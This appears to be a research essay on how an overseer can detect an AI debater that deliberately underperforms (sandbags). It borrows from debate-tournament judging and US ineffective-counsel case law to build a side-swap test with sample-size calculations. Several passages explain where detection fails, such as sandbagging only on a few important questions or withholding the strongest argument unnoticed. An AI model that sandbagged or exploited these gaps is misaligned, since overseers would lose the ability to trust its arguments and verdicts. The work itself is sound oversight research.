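An overseer who assumes that the sides are even will set L, the chance that an honest debater loses, at 50%. Five straight losses then raise the probability of sandbagging from 10% to 73%. But with the hypothetical judge described earlier, an honest debater arguing against its own view would lose 77.6% of the time. With that value of L, the same five losses raise the probability only to 23%, so most of the apparent evidence came from the overseer's wrong assumption about honest debaters.

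The overseer therefore needs to estimate L for the particular model, judge and kind of question. This requires separating how well the advocate argues from how hard its side is to defend. Results from human debaters can't replace this estimate because they come from balanced motions and expert adjudicators.

Argument quality may be better evidence of deliberate underperformance than the verdict, because disbelief doesn't seem to make arguments look worse. If a model normally writes clear, well-supported arguments against its own views but writes vague, thinly supported ones on a particular question, disbelief is a poor explanation. The question may be unusually hard, or the model may be holding back.

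A high quality rating does less to rule out deliberate underperformance than a low rating does to suggest it. GPT-5 compared arguments on clarity, relevance and evidence but wasn't asked whether a stronger argument was missing, so a debater could have withheld its best point and still scored well with a sound case.

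## Scoring the advocate separately from the side

Competitive debating has faced the same measurement problem. Students argue sides they didn't pick, some sides are harder than others, and the organisers still want the better debaters to rank highest. The *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) contains the rules of the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC), where two teams of two argue for the motion in each debate and two argue against it. Its text dates back to the 2015 championship, but WUDC overhauled it in 2021 and has amended it since, so current wording may differ. The *High School Unified Manual* (2026) governs the American school tournaments of the National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA), where each debate has one entry per side.

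### How tournaments judge people who did not choose their side

At the world debating championship, teams learn the motion and their position from a draw 15 minutes before they speak. In two American formats, policy debate and Lincoln-Douglas, every entry argues both sides during a tournament. At the national tournament, each entry argues three preliminary rounds for the motion and three against, and opponents who meet again in the elimination rounds must swap sides. A third format, Public Forum, uses a coin toss, and the winner may choose the side. This is a worse model for a test because a side's results partly reflect which entries wanted it.

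WUDC asks judges to decide as an "ordinary intelligent voter", someone who follows the news but has no specialist knowledge and no prior opinion on the motion. Otherwise, according to its manual, one side could be much harder to win simply because the judges disagreed with it. NSDA's district ballots carry a reminder about unconscious bias, and judges must step aside if they can't be fair to a particular student. An AI judge may not manage to follow such instructions, though, as the strong preferences of Carro and colleagues' judge suggest.

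In NSDA's preliminary rounds, judges pick a winner and separately give each debater points on a 30-point scale. WUDC uses a scale from 50 to 100, with 75 for an average speech, but it requires each team's combined score to be higher than that of any team ranked below it. An overseer who wants to find good advocacy on a losing side would have to drop that requirement.

NSDA requires a written reason for the decision on every debate ballot. WUDC judges explain the result aloud, and must keep their reasons, which cover what happened in the debate, separate from any advice, which can include what a team should have said but didn't. Judges may not invent arguments for a team or finish half-made ones, so a withheld argument can't earn credit in the verdict. A knowledgeable judge might mention it in the advice, though, so the advice would be the most useful part of the feedback for someone trying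 to catch sandbagging. WUDC suggests limiting this kind of advice unless a team asks for it, in case it confuses them about why they lost.

The rules differ on weak arguments that nobody attacks. WUDC's judges should give a reasonably plausible argument some credit unless another team rebuts it. NSDA tells judges on a World Schools debate ballot to mark down weak arguments even if the other team doesn't expose them. The second rule looks safer for AI debate, where the opponent may be holding back.

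In its checklist for people who set motions, WUDC advises them to judge fairness by thinking through how a debate would actually run, because counting the arguments on each side isn't enough. WUDC also warns that a motion can be balanced for novices but lopsided for experienced debaters. Organisers can check results too. If they draw sides at random and the proposing side wins 65 of 100 one-on-one debates, the motion probably favours that side, because a random draw would rarely give one side so many of the better debaters.

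### Losing on purpose and arranged results

WUDC's judging rules assume that "Teams in a debate are all aiming to win the debate." The manual lists seven duties for speakers, such as keeping to time and taking at least one interruption from the other side, but trying to win isn't among them. A team that argues feebly simply ranks lower. On the speaker scale, a score of 75 to 79 does call for "a genuine effort to engage effectively with other teams", but judges can only assess effort from the speech, so a debater who deliberately underperforms gets the same low score as one who lacks the skill to do better.

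American debate rules openly allow some results without a debate. When two entries from one school meet in a district elimination round, their coach may decide which of them advances. The bylaws of NPDA, a college debating association, give a school the points for winning a final between its own two teams "even if the debate was not held". Nobody is deceived in these cases, but the results don't show who argues better. NSDA tries to keep entries from the same school apart in the preliminary rounds, whereas AI debate often pairs two copies of one model in every round, much like entries from the same school.

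Tournament structure can also reduce the penalty for losing a round. At NSDA's national tournament, two judges vote in each of six preliminary rounds, and an entry needs eight of those twelve ballots to advance. An entry that wins all eight ballots in the first four rounds has already qualified. Everyone who qualifies starts again with a clean record, and the organisers draw the next two rounds at random within some limits. The entry could therefore deliberately lose its last two preliminary rounds to friends who still need ballots. It would give up six of the association's merit points and perhaps a distant tie-break, and if it spoke badly it could miss out on a speaker award. The rules make this possible, but that doesn't show that anyone has done it.

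Pairing by record creates a different incentive, because an entry that loses tends to get an easier opponent next. The national tournament pairs this way after the second round, matching entries that have won similar numbers of ballots. NSDA partly corrects for the advantage to losing entries by considering the strength of past opponents when it pairs entries within a group. Easier opponents also make deliberate losses harder to detect, because a debater that throws some rounds will win more of the others and its overall record will look less suspicious. An AI test should fix the schedule in advance and account for who the opponents were when scoring.

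### A score that allows for the side

A simple model separates the debater from the side. Let P be the chance that debater i beats debater j on a given question. Then

log[P / (1 − P)] = aᵢ − aⱼ + b,

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the two debaters' skills and b is the advantage of i's side, which is negative if i has the harder side. The estimate of aᵢ is debater i's side-adjusted score. This is the Elo formula with an extra term for the side, and one unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points.

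For example, if a side wins only 30% of debates between equally skilled opponents, b is −0.85. A debater who wins 40% of the time on that side has log-odds of −0.41, which is 0.44 above b. On an even question, the same debater would beat the same opponent about 61% of the time, despite losing most debates on this side.

The side-swap test checks for sandbagging by scoring the debater separately from the side it argues. Each debater argues both sides of many questions, and the overseer estimates two scores for it, one from the sides it wants to win and one from the sides it doesn't. A debater that deliberately underperforms will score lower on the sides it doesn't want to win. An honest debater that argues less well for claims it disbelieves will too, so the overseer has to subtract the part of the gap that comes from disbelief alone.

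In this invented example, the opponents and the reference debaters are as skilled as the debater under test and have no stake in the verdict. The reference debaters argue the same sides of the same questions as the debater under test.

| | Wins on wanted sides | Wins on unwanted sides | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debater under test | 60% | 40% | 0.81 |
| Reference debaters on the same sides | 55% | 45% | 0.40 |
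| Gap after allowing for the side | | | 0.41 |
| Innocent belief gap (assumed) | | | 0.20 |
| Unexplained gap | | | 0.21 |

After the subtractions, 60% against 40% becomes the equivalent of 50% against 45% on even questions. The remaining gap could come from sandbagging or from an error in either of the subtracted figures.

The reference debaters are essential because if every debater wants the same verdict, they will all argue the unwanted side badly, and the scoring model will overestimate how hard that side is to defend. When two copies of one AI debate each other, their skills cancel. If holding back lowers the unwanted side's log-odds by g, the log-odds for the wanted side are b + g, and no number of debates between the copies can separate b from g.

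Where neutral debaters aren't available, the overseer could instead tell the debater, in a randomly chosen half of the debates, that a win for its side would lead to something the debater dislikes. This doesn't make the side harder to defend, so a drop in performance can't be due to b. The method only works if the debater believes what it is told.

Evaluators need to measure the innocent belief gap separately, on questions where the debater disbelieves one side but has no apparent reason to care about the verdict. If they measured it on questions where they suspect sandbagging, they would count any sandbagging as part of the innocent gap and then subtract it.

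The model also assumes that a side is equally hard for everyone, but WUDC's warning about novices and experts suggests that it often isn't. Reference debaters should therefore be about as capable as the debater under test, which may be hard to arrange if that debater is the strongest model available. The test also measures only the difference between sides, so it misses a debater that argues equally badly on both, although such a debater has to lose debates on the side it agrees with too.

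### How many debates the test needs

The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. In other words, the test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gap, and detect a gap of the specified size 80% of the time. To distinguish win rates p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄, each condition needs about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

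debates. If a debater wins 50% on wanted sides, the requirement depends on its win rate on unwanted ones:

| Win rate on unwanted sides | Debates needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 95 |
| 40% | about 390 |
| 45% | about 1,570 |
| 47.75% | about 7,750 |

Telling 40% from 50% therefore takes about 780 debates in all. This is practical with AI debaters, and each model in Carro and colleagues' study had 435 debates for its own view and 435 against it. But those debates covered only 145 questions, and if a judge tends to pick the same side every time a question comes up, repeating the question adds less information than using a new one. A safer design would use about 390 questions and have the debater argue each side of each question once.

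These figures also assume the expected gap is known. If the overseer has to estimate it from reference debaters, they must measure four win rates instead of two, each with its own sampling error. Finding an excess gap of 10 percentage points then takes about 785 debates for each win rate, or more than 3,100 altogether. An overseer who plans to penalize a debater based on the result would want a false alarm rate below 5%, which takes even more debates.

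The last row of the table is the most worrying. Say a debater wins half of its honest debates but only 5% of those it throws. It has to throw about 22% of its debates on unwanted sides to bring its win rate on those sides down to 40%. If it throws only 5%, its win rate is 47.75%, and the test needs about 7,750 debates per condition to detect the difference. The side-swap test can catch a debater that habitually sandbags on sides it dislikes, but it will probably miss one that sandbags only on a few important questions.

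### Judges who don't know what is missing

WUDC judges are often experienced debaters, but they mostly judge as if they knew less than they do. Following the manual, they imagine a bright student whose degree has nothing to do with the motion. Once they have decided, they can use everything they know to tell a team which argument it overlooked. A weak AI judge lacks that extra knowledge, so it might follow the rules for reaching a verdict perfectly well and still have no useful advice to give, because it missed the same argument.

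The side-swap test partly gets around this, since the judge only has to find the weaker case less convincing often enough to affect the win rates, even if it doesn't notice that anything is missing. But a judge that pays little attention to the arguments will hide the gap in win rates. If it decides half of its debates on the arguments and the other half effectively at random, a gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 5, and the test needs four times as many debates to detect it. Mislabelling a quarter of the sides as wanted or unwanted also halves the gap, and such mistakes are easy to make if the debater isn't honest about its preferences.

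Before relying on a judge, an overseer can test whether it notices missing arguments. The overseer could take debates in which a debater made a strong argument, delete that argument from half of the transcripts, and see how much the verdicts change. If they hardly change, the judge wouldn't react to a withheld argument either, and finding no gap in the side-swap test would mean very little. The overseer could also ask the judge whether each transcript lacks an important argument. This test must include complete transcripts, because otherwise a judge that always answers yes would get a perfect score.

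Other debaters can supply some of the knowledge that the judge lacks. Several will have argued the same side of the same question, so the overseer can list their points and have the judge check which ones the suspect left out. This is much easier for the judge than thinking of the arguments itself. One omission proves little, but it would be hard to excuse a debater that regularly leaves out the strongest points on sides it rejects and rarely does so on sides it favours. The list is least helpful when the suspect is much more capable than the other debaters, because they may never have thought of the argument it withheld.

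## The legal test for inadequate counsel

The side-swap test can use hundreds of debates to show that a debater holds back, but an overseer also has to decide whether to trust the verdict of a single debate. American courts face the same decision when a convicted defendant complains about their lawyer. The US Constitution's Sixth Amendment gives people accused of crimes the right to a lawyer's help, and the Supreme Court reads this as a right to effective help. Judges have therefore had to decide how badly a lawyer must fail for them to overturn a verdict.

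### What a defendant has to prove

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Strickland v. Washington* (1984). In September 1976, David Washington committed a series of crimes in Florida, including three murders. Against his lawyer's advice, he confessed to two of the murders, pleaded guilty, and let a judge decide the sentence without a jury. The lawyer, who was experienced in criminal defense, worked hard at first but came to feel the case was hopeless.

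The lawyer prepared for the sentencing hearing by talking to Washington and telephoning Washington's wife and mother. He didn't look for other character witnesses or ask for a psychiatric examination. He relied on what Washington had already told the judge about his remorse and his money troubles, partly because the judge was known to respect people who admitted their crimes. New evidence would also have let the prosecution cross-examine Washington and call its own psychiatrist. The judge sentenced Washington to death, and Washington challenged the sentence with statements from 14 friends, neighbours and relatives who would have testified for him.

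Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Court, held that a defendant must prove both deficient performance and prejudice. A lawyer's performance is deficient if it falls below "an objective standard of reasonableness" under the profession's prevailing norms. To prove prejudice, or harm to the outcome, the defendant must show a "reasonable probability" that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors. O'Connor defined this as a probability high enough to undermine confidence in the outcome.

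The Court rejected both a lower threshold and a higher one. A defendant must show more than a conceivable effect on the result, since nearly everything a lawyer does has one. But the defendant doesn't have to show that the errors more likely than not changed the result. Courts usually require that of someone who finds new evidence after a fair trial, whereas a defendant with a bad lawyer lacked one of the things that make a trial fair.

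Washington lost on both points. The Court considered his lawyer's plan reasonable, and thought the missing witnesses would have added little to what the judge already knew. It also told lower courts that they needn't assess the lawyer's performance if they can more easily dismiss a claim for lack of prejudice.

### Why courts presume that lawyers are competent

A court must begin with a strong presumption that the lawyer acted competently. The defendant has to overcome the possibility that a questionable decision was "sound trial strategy". O'Connor's first reason was that a failed tactic looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. She also pointed out that even the best lawyers would defend the same client differently, so no checklist could cover every reasonable defence.

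Her other reasons concern lawyers' independence. If courts closely examined lawyers' every decision, many convictions would lead to a second trial about the lawyer. Lawyers might then defend their clients less boldly or refuse to take assigned cases. These reasons rest on trust in the legal profession to maintain standards that the courts can rely on.

The presumption is strongest when the lawyer investigated thoroughly before choosing a strategy. The Court called such choices "virtually unchallengeable", but said that a choice made after a partial investigation is reasonable only to the extent that the lawyer had good reason to stop investigating.

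In practice, courts have often been more generous to lawyers. *Strategery's Refuge* (Seeds, 2009) reviewed federal appeals decisions on death sentences from 2000 onwards and found that lawyers who had prepared poorly could still explain the gaps afterwards as tactics. For example, a lawyer who never looked into a client's mental illness might argue that the jury would have found the evidence frightening. Between 2000 and 2005, the Supreme Court ruled in three death penalty cases that lawyers' investigations were inadequate, but Seeds found that lower courts could still use its older, more lenient rulings to accept such excuses.

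AI debaters would make this problem worse, because a language model can produce a plausible strategic reason for almost any omission. An overseer should give more weight to what the debater considered before the debate than to how it explains itself later. The overseer could, for example, ask it to list the best arguments for both answers before it learns its side. A debater that already cares about the verdict could still weaken one of the lists, but it would have to do so before knowing whether it would be assigned the side it rejects.

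### Marshall's dissent

Only Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected the new test. He thought that lawyers would learn "almost nothing" from being told to behave reasonably, and that judges would fall back on their own intuitions. He agreed that lawyers need freedom to choose tactics, but argued that courts could set uniform standards for much of their other work, such as preparing for trial, conferring with the client and objecting in time to a judge's mistakes. Justice William Brennan, who accepted the test but not the death sentence, replied that courts could develop more specific principles case by case.

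Marshall's objection to the prejudice requirement matters more for AI debate. He argued that a good lawyer can sometimes defeat a case that looks unbeatable, and that a court reading the transcript years later can't tell how the evidence would have held up against one. Worse, the record may lack evidence of harm because the lawyer was incompetent. Marshall would have ordered a new trial whenever a lawyer fell below the required standard, whether or not it affected the result. He also thought that even a plainly guilty defendant has a right to a fair procedure, and so to a lawyer who fights the case.

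The majority found nothing in the record to suggest that the lawyer's despair had distorted his judgment. Marshall again disagreed, and thought it made the lawyer's failure to investigate "particularly suspicious". Both readings fit the facts, since a lawyer who sees little hope may sensibly save his effort for one good argument or may simply stop trying. An overseer would have the same trouble telling strategy from lack of effort in a debater known to think its side is wrong.

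### When courts presume harm

On the same day, the Court decided the companion case, *United States v. Cronic* (1984), about a man accused of a $9.4 million fraud involving bad checks. His lawyer withdrew shortly before the trial, and the judge appointed a young real estate lawyer who had never tried a case before a jury. The new lawyer had 25 days to prepare, while the government had spent four and a half years investigating. An appeals court overturned the conviction because of these circumstances, without examining how well the lawyer had performed.

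The Supreme Court reversed that decision, but it also described three circumstances so likely to harm a defendant that he doesn't have to prove the harm. The first is having no lawyer at a critical stage of the case. The second is having a lawyer who entirely fails to put the prosecution's case to "meaningful adversarial testing". The third is a situation in which even a good lawyer could hardly help, as when an Alabama court in the 1930s gave several young men facing execution a lawyer on the morning of their trial. Cronic's circumstances were harsh but didn't qualify, so he had to point to specific errors.

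*Bell v. Cone* (2002) made the second exception much narrower. Gary Cone had killed an elderly couple. At his sentencing hearing, his lawyer called no witnesses. The lawyer also gave up his closing argument, because a junior prosecutor had just given a subdued closing speech and a defence reply would have let a far more persuasive senior prosecutor speak last. The Supreme Court ruled that a lawyer's failure to test the prosecution's case "must be complete" before a court can presume harm. Failures at particular points, however important, fall under the ordinary two-part test.

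*Cuyler v. Sullivan* (1980) covers lawyers with divided loyalties. Two lawyers represented three men accused of the same two murders. John Sullivan went on trial first, and his lawyers called no witnesses. The jury convicted him, and later juries acquitted the other two. One of the lawyers afterwards testified that he hadn't wanted to expose the defence witnesses before the remaining trials. The Supreme Court held that a defendant who raised no objection at trial must show that the lawyer had an actual conflict of interest that made the lawyer's performance worse. The defendant doesn't have to show that this affected the verdict.

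Divided loyalty harms a client mostly through what the lawyer leaves out. Marshall quoted an earlier case in which the Court said the harm lies in what the advocate "finds himself compelled to refrain from doing". This makes the harm hard to measure afterwards, which is one reason the Court gave for not requiring defendants to prove it.

Courts disagree about which conflicts of interest qualify for the lighter *Sullivan* test. A Fifth Circuit ruling, *Perillo v. Johnson* (2000), defines an actual conflict in terms of a lawyer's other clients, past or present. When the conflict comes from a former client, a defendant may still have to prove prejudice, according to FindLaw's *Sixth Amendment Right to Effective Assistance of Counsel*. A Fifth Circuit panel split over whether the test applied to a lawyer's own interests in the case of Betty Lou Beets, whose lawyer had a contract for the media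 rights to her story. The full court later decided that it didn't. An AI system has no other clients, so any stake it has in a verdict would look more like the personal interest of Beets's lawyer than the loyalties of Sullivan's lawyers to their other clients.

### Lawyers who turned against their clients

Some appeals courts have been more willing to presume harm when the lawyer sided with the prosecution. In *Osborn v. Shillinger* (1988), the Tenth Circuit heard the case of a man who had pleaded guilty and been sentenced to death in Wyoming. His lawyer told the press that the client had no evidence for his claims and was playing a game to get attention. At the sentencing hearing, the lawyer compared the client and his accomplices to sharks in a feeding frenzy.

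Prosecutors had privately told the judge that Osborn was the group's ringleader, which became the key reason for the death sentence. The lawyer's most instructive failure was that he never challenged this claim, apparently because he believed it. Yet there was evidence against it, and one of the accomplices later testified that he himself had been the leader. The Tenth Circuit ruled that a defence lawyer must present conflicting evidence to the court, "not judge the issue for himself". It upheld a lower court's decision in Osborn's favour because the lawyer was both unprepared and disloyal.

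In the Sixth Circuit's *Rickman v. Bell* (1997), a court-appointed lawyer repeatedly showed contempt for his client, Rickman, who had carried out a contract killing. Tennessee argued that the lawyer was trying to make the jury see Rickman as abnormal and pity him. The judges agreed that Rickman couldn't prove prejudice, because the evidence against him was overwhelming, but they ruled for him two to one because, in the majority's view, the lawyer had given him "a second prosecutor" instead of a defence. A Tennessee trial judge had earlier found nothing shocking in the lawyer's methods, adding that he had long known him as a worthy and resourceful lawyer, which suggests that a good reputation can protect an advocate who has stopped trying in one case.

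The Ninth Circuit's *U.S. v. Swanson* (1991) quotes the Tenth Circuit's view that a lawyer who sympathises with the prosecution is considerably worse than one with loyalties to other defendants. The prosecution's interests necessarily conflict with the defendant's, whereas other defendants' interests may overlap with them. A debater that favours its opponent has the same kind of conflict with its assigned side.

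These rulings mostly involve lawyers who made their hostility obvious. *Rickman* came before *Bell v. Cone*, so a court today would first ask whether the lawyer failed throughout the proceeding. But the exception has survived. Criminal Legal News describes a recent Seventh Circuit ruling that applied it to a lawyer who attended a sentencing hearing but had abandoned the client. A court would still probably apply only the ordinary test to a lawyer who politely omits the best argument.

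### What lawyers may do when they reject the case

The law doesn't expect lawyers to believe in their cases, but it limits how they can act on their disbelief. In a footnote to *Cronic*, the Court explained that a lawyer needn't do anything impossible or unethical, and can't create a defence where none exists. But if the client wants a trial, the lawyer must still make the prosecution prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. An AI debater assigned a false answer could likewise be useful and honest by pressing its opponent to justify each step.

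Lawyers who think an appeal is hopeless have a formal way to say so. In *Anders v. California* (1967), an appointed lawyer had written to the court that the appeal had no merit, and the Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough. A lawyer who has studied the case conscientiously and finds the appeal wholly frivolous may ask to withdraw, but must file a brief identifying anything in the record that might arguably support the appeal. The client can add points. The court then examines the record itself, and if it finds an arguable point, it must make sure the client has a lawyer to argue it.

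*Smith v. Robbins* (2000) allowed states to use other procedures that protect the client adequately. In California's version, the lawyer summarises the case without calling it frivolous, asks the court to check the record for arguable issues, and remains available to argue them. A defendant who thinks the lawyer should have filed a full brief must meet both parts of the *Strickland* test, so courts don't presume harm just because a lawyer wrongly used the procedure.

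A debater that wants to concede could file something similar, listing the best points for its side so that the overseer can pass them to another advocate. This is safer than a bare concession, but the list could omit the strongest point. In court, a judge who understands the record can catch such an omission. A weak AI judge may not be able to, in which case the second advocate should get the original question as well as the list.

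In *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986), Emanuel Whiteside had killed a man and pleaded self-defence. He had consistently told his lawyer that he hadn't seen a gun in the victim's hand, but shortly before the trial he said he would testify that he had seen something metallic. The lawyer threatened to tell the judge if he did, so Whiteside left it out, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected his complaint, because the right to a lawyer doesn't include help with perjury. A debater that won't invent a quotation is in much the same position as Whiteside's lawyer. But this exception covers known falsehoods, and extending it to every claim an advocate doubts would be dangerous. Justice Harry Blackmun warned, in a separate opinion that the Tenth Circuit quoted against Osborn's lawyer, that lawyers who take over the job of deciding the facts may deprive their clients of loyal advocacy.

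In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), Robert McCoy was accused of killing three members of his estranged wife's family and insisted that he was innocent. His lawyer thought the evidence was overwhelming and told the jury that McCoy had killed them, hoping to save him from execution. The jury sentenced McCoy to death, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial. A lawyer may choose the arguments, but the defendant decides whether to admit guilt. As FindLaw explains, a court doesn't ask about prejudice when a lawyer takes over this kind of decision.

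That rule doesn't carry over well to debate. It protects a person's right to choose the goal of their own defence, but an assigned answer has no such right, and the overseer is better off if a debater openly concedes when its opponent is correct. The division of labour does carry over, in that the advocate chooses how to argue and somebody else chooses the goal.

### Applying the structure to AI debate

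When an AI debater loses, an overseer deciding whether to rely on the verdict should first check whether the debater had a known conflict. If it did, the rest of the inquiry is unnecessary.

The Supreme Court's reasons for presuming harm apply well to AI debaters and red-teamers. The effect of a conflict is just as hard to measure, and the overseer chooses the advocates and can often spot conflicts in advance. For example, if a plan would give copies of a model more freedom, that model shouldn't be the only one looking for flaws in it. Two copies of one model debating such a plan resemble Sullivan's lawyers, because both sides share any stake the model has in the outcome.

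A debater's disbelief in its assigned side shouldn't by itself count as a conflict of interest. Disbelief is so common under random assignment that presuming harm from it would void a large share of debates. The experiments with human debaters also suggest that people who want to win can argue well for claims they doubt. Finding a conflict should require some reason to think the debater cares who wins for reasons other than its reward for winning.

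The presumption can be broader than in court because the remedy is much cheaper. Courts worry about the cost of retrials and about cases that never end, whereas an overseer can usually run another debate with a different advocate. If a new debate costs c, a wrong verdict costs L, and q is the chance that a new debate would correct a wrong verdict, then the new debate is worthwhile whenever

qL > c.

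If repeating the debate costs $5 and a wrong verdict costs $10,000, q only has to exceed 0.05% to justify a repeat. But if the new advocate shares the conflict, q may be close to zero however many times the overseer repeats the debate.

If there is no known conflict, the overseer can use the two-part test. It would judge the debater's performance by comparing it with that of others that argued the same side, allowing for what the debater could have known and could fit into its turns. For example, a critic limited to 150 words isn't deficient for making three good objections and leaving out a fourth.

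Prejudice is easier to measure in an AI debate than in court, at least when someone knows what was omitted. The overseer can add the missing argument to the transcript and have the judge decide both versions many times. Suppose the side loses 80 of 100 verdicts without the argument and 45 of 100 with it. If adding the argument never turns a win into a loss, it would have reversed 35 of the 80 losses, or 44%. That is surely enough to undermine confidence in the result, though it doesn't show that the omission more likely than not changed it. The opponent should be allowed to answer the added argument, or the test will exaggerate its effect.

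### Where the structure breaks down

Overseers should be more reluctant to borrow the presumption of competence than any other part of the test. Courts presume that a lawyer tried because lawyers train for years, need a licence and can lose it, and have a reputation to protect. AI developers can train a model to argue hard, but the overseer needs to find out whether that training worked and so can't presume it did. O'Connor's concern for lawyers' independence also has less force for AI, because close scrutiny won't make a model refuse assigned cases, although it might encourage a debater to include every minor point so that nobody can accuse it of leaving one out. Her warning about hindsight still applies in full.

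A mistaken presumption would also do more concentrated damage with a model than with lawyers. If 2% of lawyers were disloyal and 1,000 defendants each drew one at random, about 20 would get a disloyal lawyer. If a model has a 2% chance of being disloyal and argues in 1,000 debates, the expected number of affected debates is still 20, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. Courts can tolerate a few disloyal lawyers more easily than an overseer can tolerate a 2% chance that the model is disloyal in every debate.

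The objective standard has a different weakness. It sets the same minimum for all lawyers, whatever their talent, so a brilliant lawyer who does an average job passes. Similarly, a debater that could win 90% of its debates on a certain kind of question, where competent debaters win 50%, could deliberately lose many of them and still look reasonable. To catch this, the overseer needs to compare the debater's performance with its best work.

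Marshall's complaint about the record becomes more serious as debaters improve. Washington's new lawyers found 14 people who could show the courts what his first lawyer had missed, and judges could understand what they said. When the debater is the most capable model available, there may be nobody who can show what it left out. Under the legal rules, the verdict would then stand, because the burden of proof is on whoever challenges it. In AI debate, developers who want to rely on a verdict should instead have to show, before the debate, that whichever side loses will have used its best arguments.

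## Lawyers who lose on purpose

When a defence lawyer does a bad enough job, a court may throw out the verdict. A lawyer who expects to lose might therefore help the client most by defending the case badly. An overseer who reruns a debate whenever one side argued poorly would create a similar incentive.

### A lawyer who slept through a murder trial

In January 1984, a Texas jury convicted Calvin Burdine of murdering a man during a robbery, and the court sentenced him to death. The jury had heard less than 13 hours of proceedings. The Fifth Circuit's *Burdine v. Johnson* (2001) recounts that three jurors and the court clerk later testified that Burdine's court-appointed lawyer, Joe Cannon, repeatedly dozed while the prosecutor questioned witnesses. One juror remembered him sleeping for about ten minutes at a stretch. Cannon said he had a habit of closing his eyes and tilting his head to concentrate.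 The judge, the prosecutor and a fourth juror hadn't noticed anything.

Texas's highest criminal court accepted that Cannon had slept, but refused to overturn the conviction because Burdine hadn't met the *Strickland* test. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, holding that a lawyer who is repeatedly unconscious while the prosecution presents evidence is equivalent to an absent one, so a court must presume harm. Burdine then agreed with prosecutors to a life sentence with the possibility of parole.

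Egnor (2025) argues in *In the Sixth Round, You Go Down (On Your Sword)* that a slightly better defence might have led to Burdine's execution. If his lawyer, Cannon, had stayed awake and made a few obvious objections, Burdine would probably still have been convicted, but he would have had a much weaker appeal. There is no evidence that Cannon planned this, and he could hardly have foreseen it, since the Supreme Court didn't decide *Strickland* and *Cronic* until four months after the trial.

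### Boggs's argument for a poor investigation

In *Poindexter v. Mitchell* (2006), the Sixth Circuit reviewed the case of Dewaine Poindexter, whom an Ohio jury had convicted in 1985 of murdering his former girlfriend's new partner. All three judges agreed that his lawyers hadn't looked hard enough for evidence that might have persuaded the jury to spare his life. They let the conviction stand but told Ohio to hold a new sentencing hearing within 180 days or give up the death sentence.

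Chief Judge Danny Boggs accepted that the law required this result, but wrote separately to complain that it created a "moral hazard". His argument runs as follows:

1. Prisoners in the Sixth Circuit mostly escape a death sentence by showing that their lawyer handled the sentencing badly. If the lawyer does everything right and the jury still isn't persuaded, the client will probably be executed.
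2. A thorough investigation does little to sway the jury. In Boggs's example, it raises a repellent client's chance of avoiding a death sentence from 10% to 12%. Evidence of a violent childhood may even hurt, because jurors may decide that the client will never change.
3. A poor investigation gives the client a 50% to 99% chance of overturning the sentence 10 to 15 years later. As Boggs read the court's past decisions, the client needn't even show that the missing evidence would have helped.
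4. The gain on appeal therefore far outweighs the added risk at trial. The client gets many more years of life and may never face execution.

Boggs said the court's decisions made such reasoning "virtually inevitable", though he said he wasn't accusing any actual lawyer of it. Judge Richard Suhrheinrich agreed.

The argument depends heavily on the third step and on what happens after a court overturns the sentence. Let r be the chance that a court overturns a death sentence because of a poor investigation. If the client can't be sentenced to death again, the chance of escaping execution is 10% + 90% × r. But Poindexter only won another hearing. If a second jury hears all the evidence and spares the client 12% of the time, the chance is 10% + 90% × r × 12%. With full effort, the chance is 12%, ignoring any other grounds for appeal.

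Egnor reports that prisoners who blamed their lawyers won 33% of the time in the Sixth Circuit and 1.4% in the Fifth. The table lists those rates alongside Boggs's.

| Chance that a court overturns the sentence (r) | Client escapes, if reversal is final | Client escapes, if reversal brings a new hearing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (Fifth Circuit) | 11.3% | 10.2% |
| 33% (Sixth Circuit) | 39.7% | 13.6% |
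| 50% (Boggs's low figure) | 55.0% | 15.4% |
| 99% (Boggs's high figure) | 99.1% | 20.7% |

At the Fifth Circuit's rate, the tactic does worse than full effort in both columns. At the Sixth Circuit's rate, it does better, but only barely if the client has to face another jury. These rates mostly reflect lawyers who weren't trying to fail, and a lawyer who was trying to might leave the client better grounds for appeal. The table also omits the years of life gained during the appeals and the chance that prosecutors will settle, as they did with Burdine.

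### Whether the tactic works

Judge Martha Craig Daughtrey agreed that Poindexter should get a new hearing, but she was dismayed by what she saw as an attack on dedicated lawyers. She compared losing on purpose to playing Russian roulette with a client's life. In more than 30 years as an appeals judge, she had found that lawyers failed these clients because they lacked relevant experience, time or money.

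Daughtrey was probably right about most bad investigations. But Boggs was describing an incentive, which can exist even if few lawyers act on it. Egnor adds that a lawyer would most likely try the tactic out of concern for the client, which Daughtrey saw as a safeguard.

*Tactical Ineffective Assistance in Capital Trials* (Graham, 2008) disputes the incentive itself. Graham concludes that withholding evidence at sentencing is usually, though not necessarily always, bad strategy. A lawyer rarely knows enough during a trial to foresee whether it will help the client, and it can backfire in several ways.

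Burdine's case shows how badly it could go wrong. Texas set at least six execution dates for him, and a judge once stopped the execution just 45 minutes before it was due. During his appeals, Congress passed a law that made such appeals harder to win.

Graham's reply is less reassuring about AI debaters because a debater in training gets its reward after every debate, while a lawyer may wait 15 years to learn whether a bad defence helped. If the debater tends to get better results from reruns, reinforcement learning could teach it to argue badly at the right moments, even if it never understands why that helps.

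### Weak penalties and convenient confessions

Egnor is more inclined than Graham to think the tactic rational, partly because the lawyer risks so little. In Utah, a member of the state bar's ethics committee checked five years of disciplinary summaries and couldn't find one defence lawyer punished because a court had ruled them ineffective. In many states, a convicted client can't sue for malpractice without proof of innocence or an exoneration. Lawyers' reputations rarely suffer, since complaints of ineffectiveness are routine and courts often don't name the lawyer.

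Egnor's evidence that lawyers lose on purpose is weaker. Prisoners blame their lawyers in 81% of federal petitions against death sentences and about half of other petitions, even though most states require extra experience for death penalty work. Egnor infers that something besides incompetence is involved. But a prisoner facing execution has more reason to try every available argument. Egnor also acknowledges that nobody has studied how often lawyers fail on purpose.

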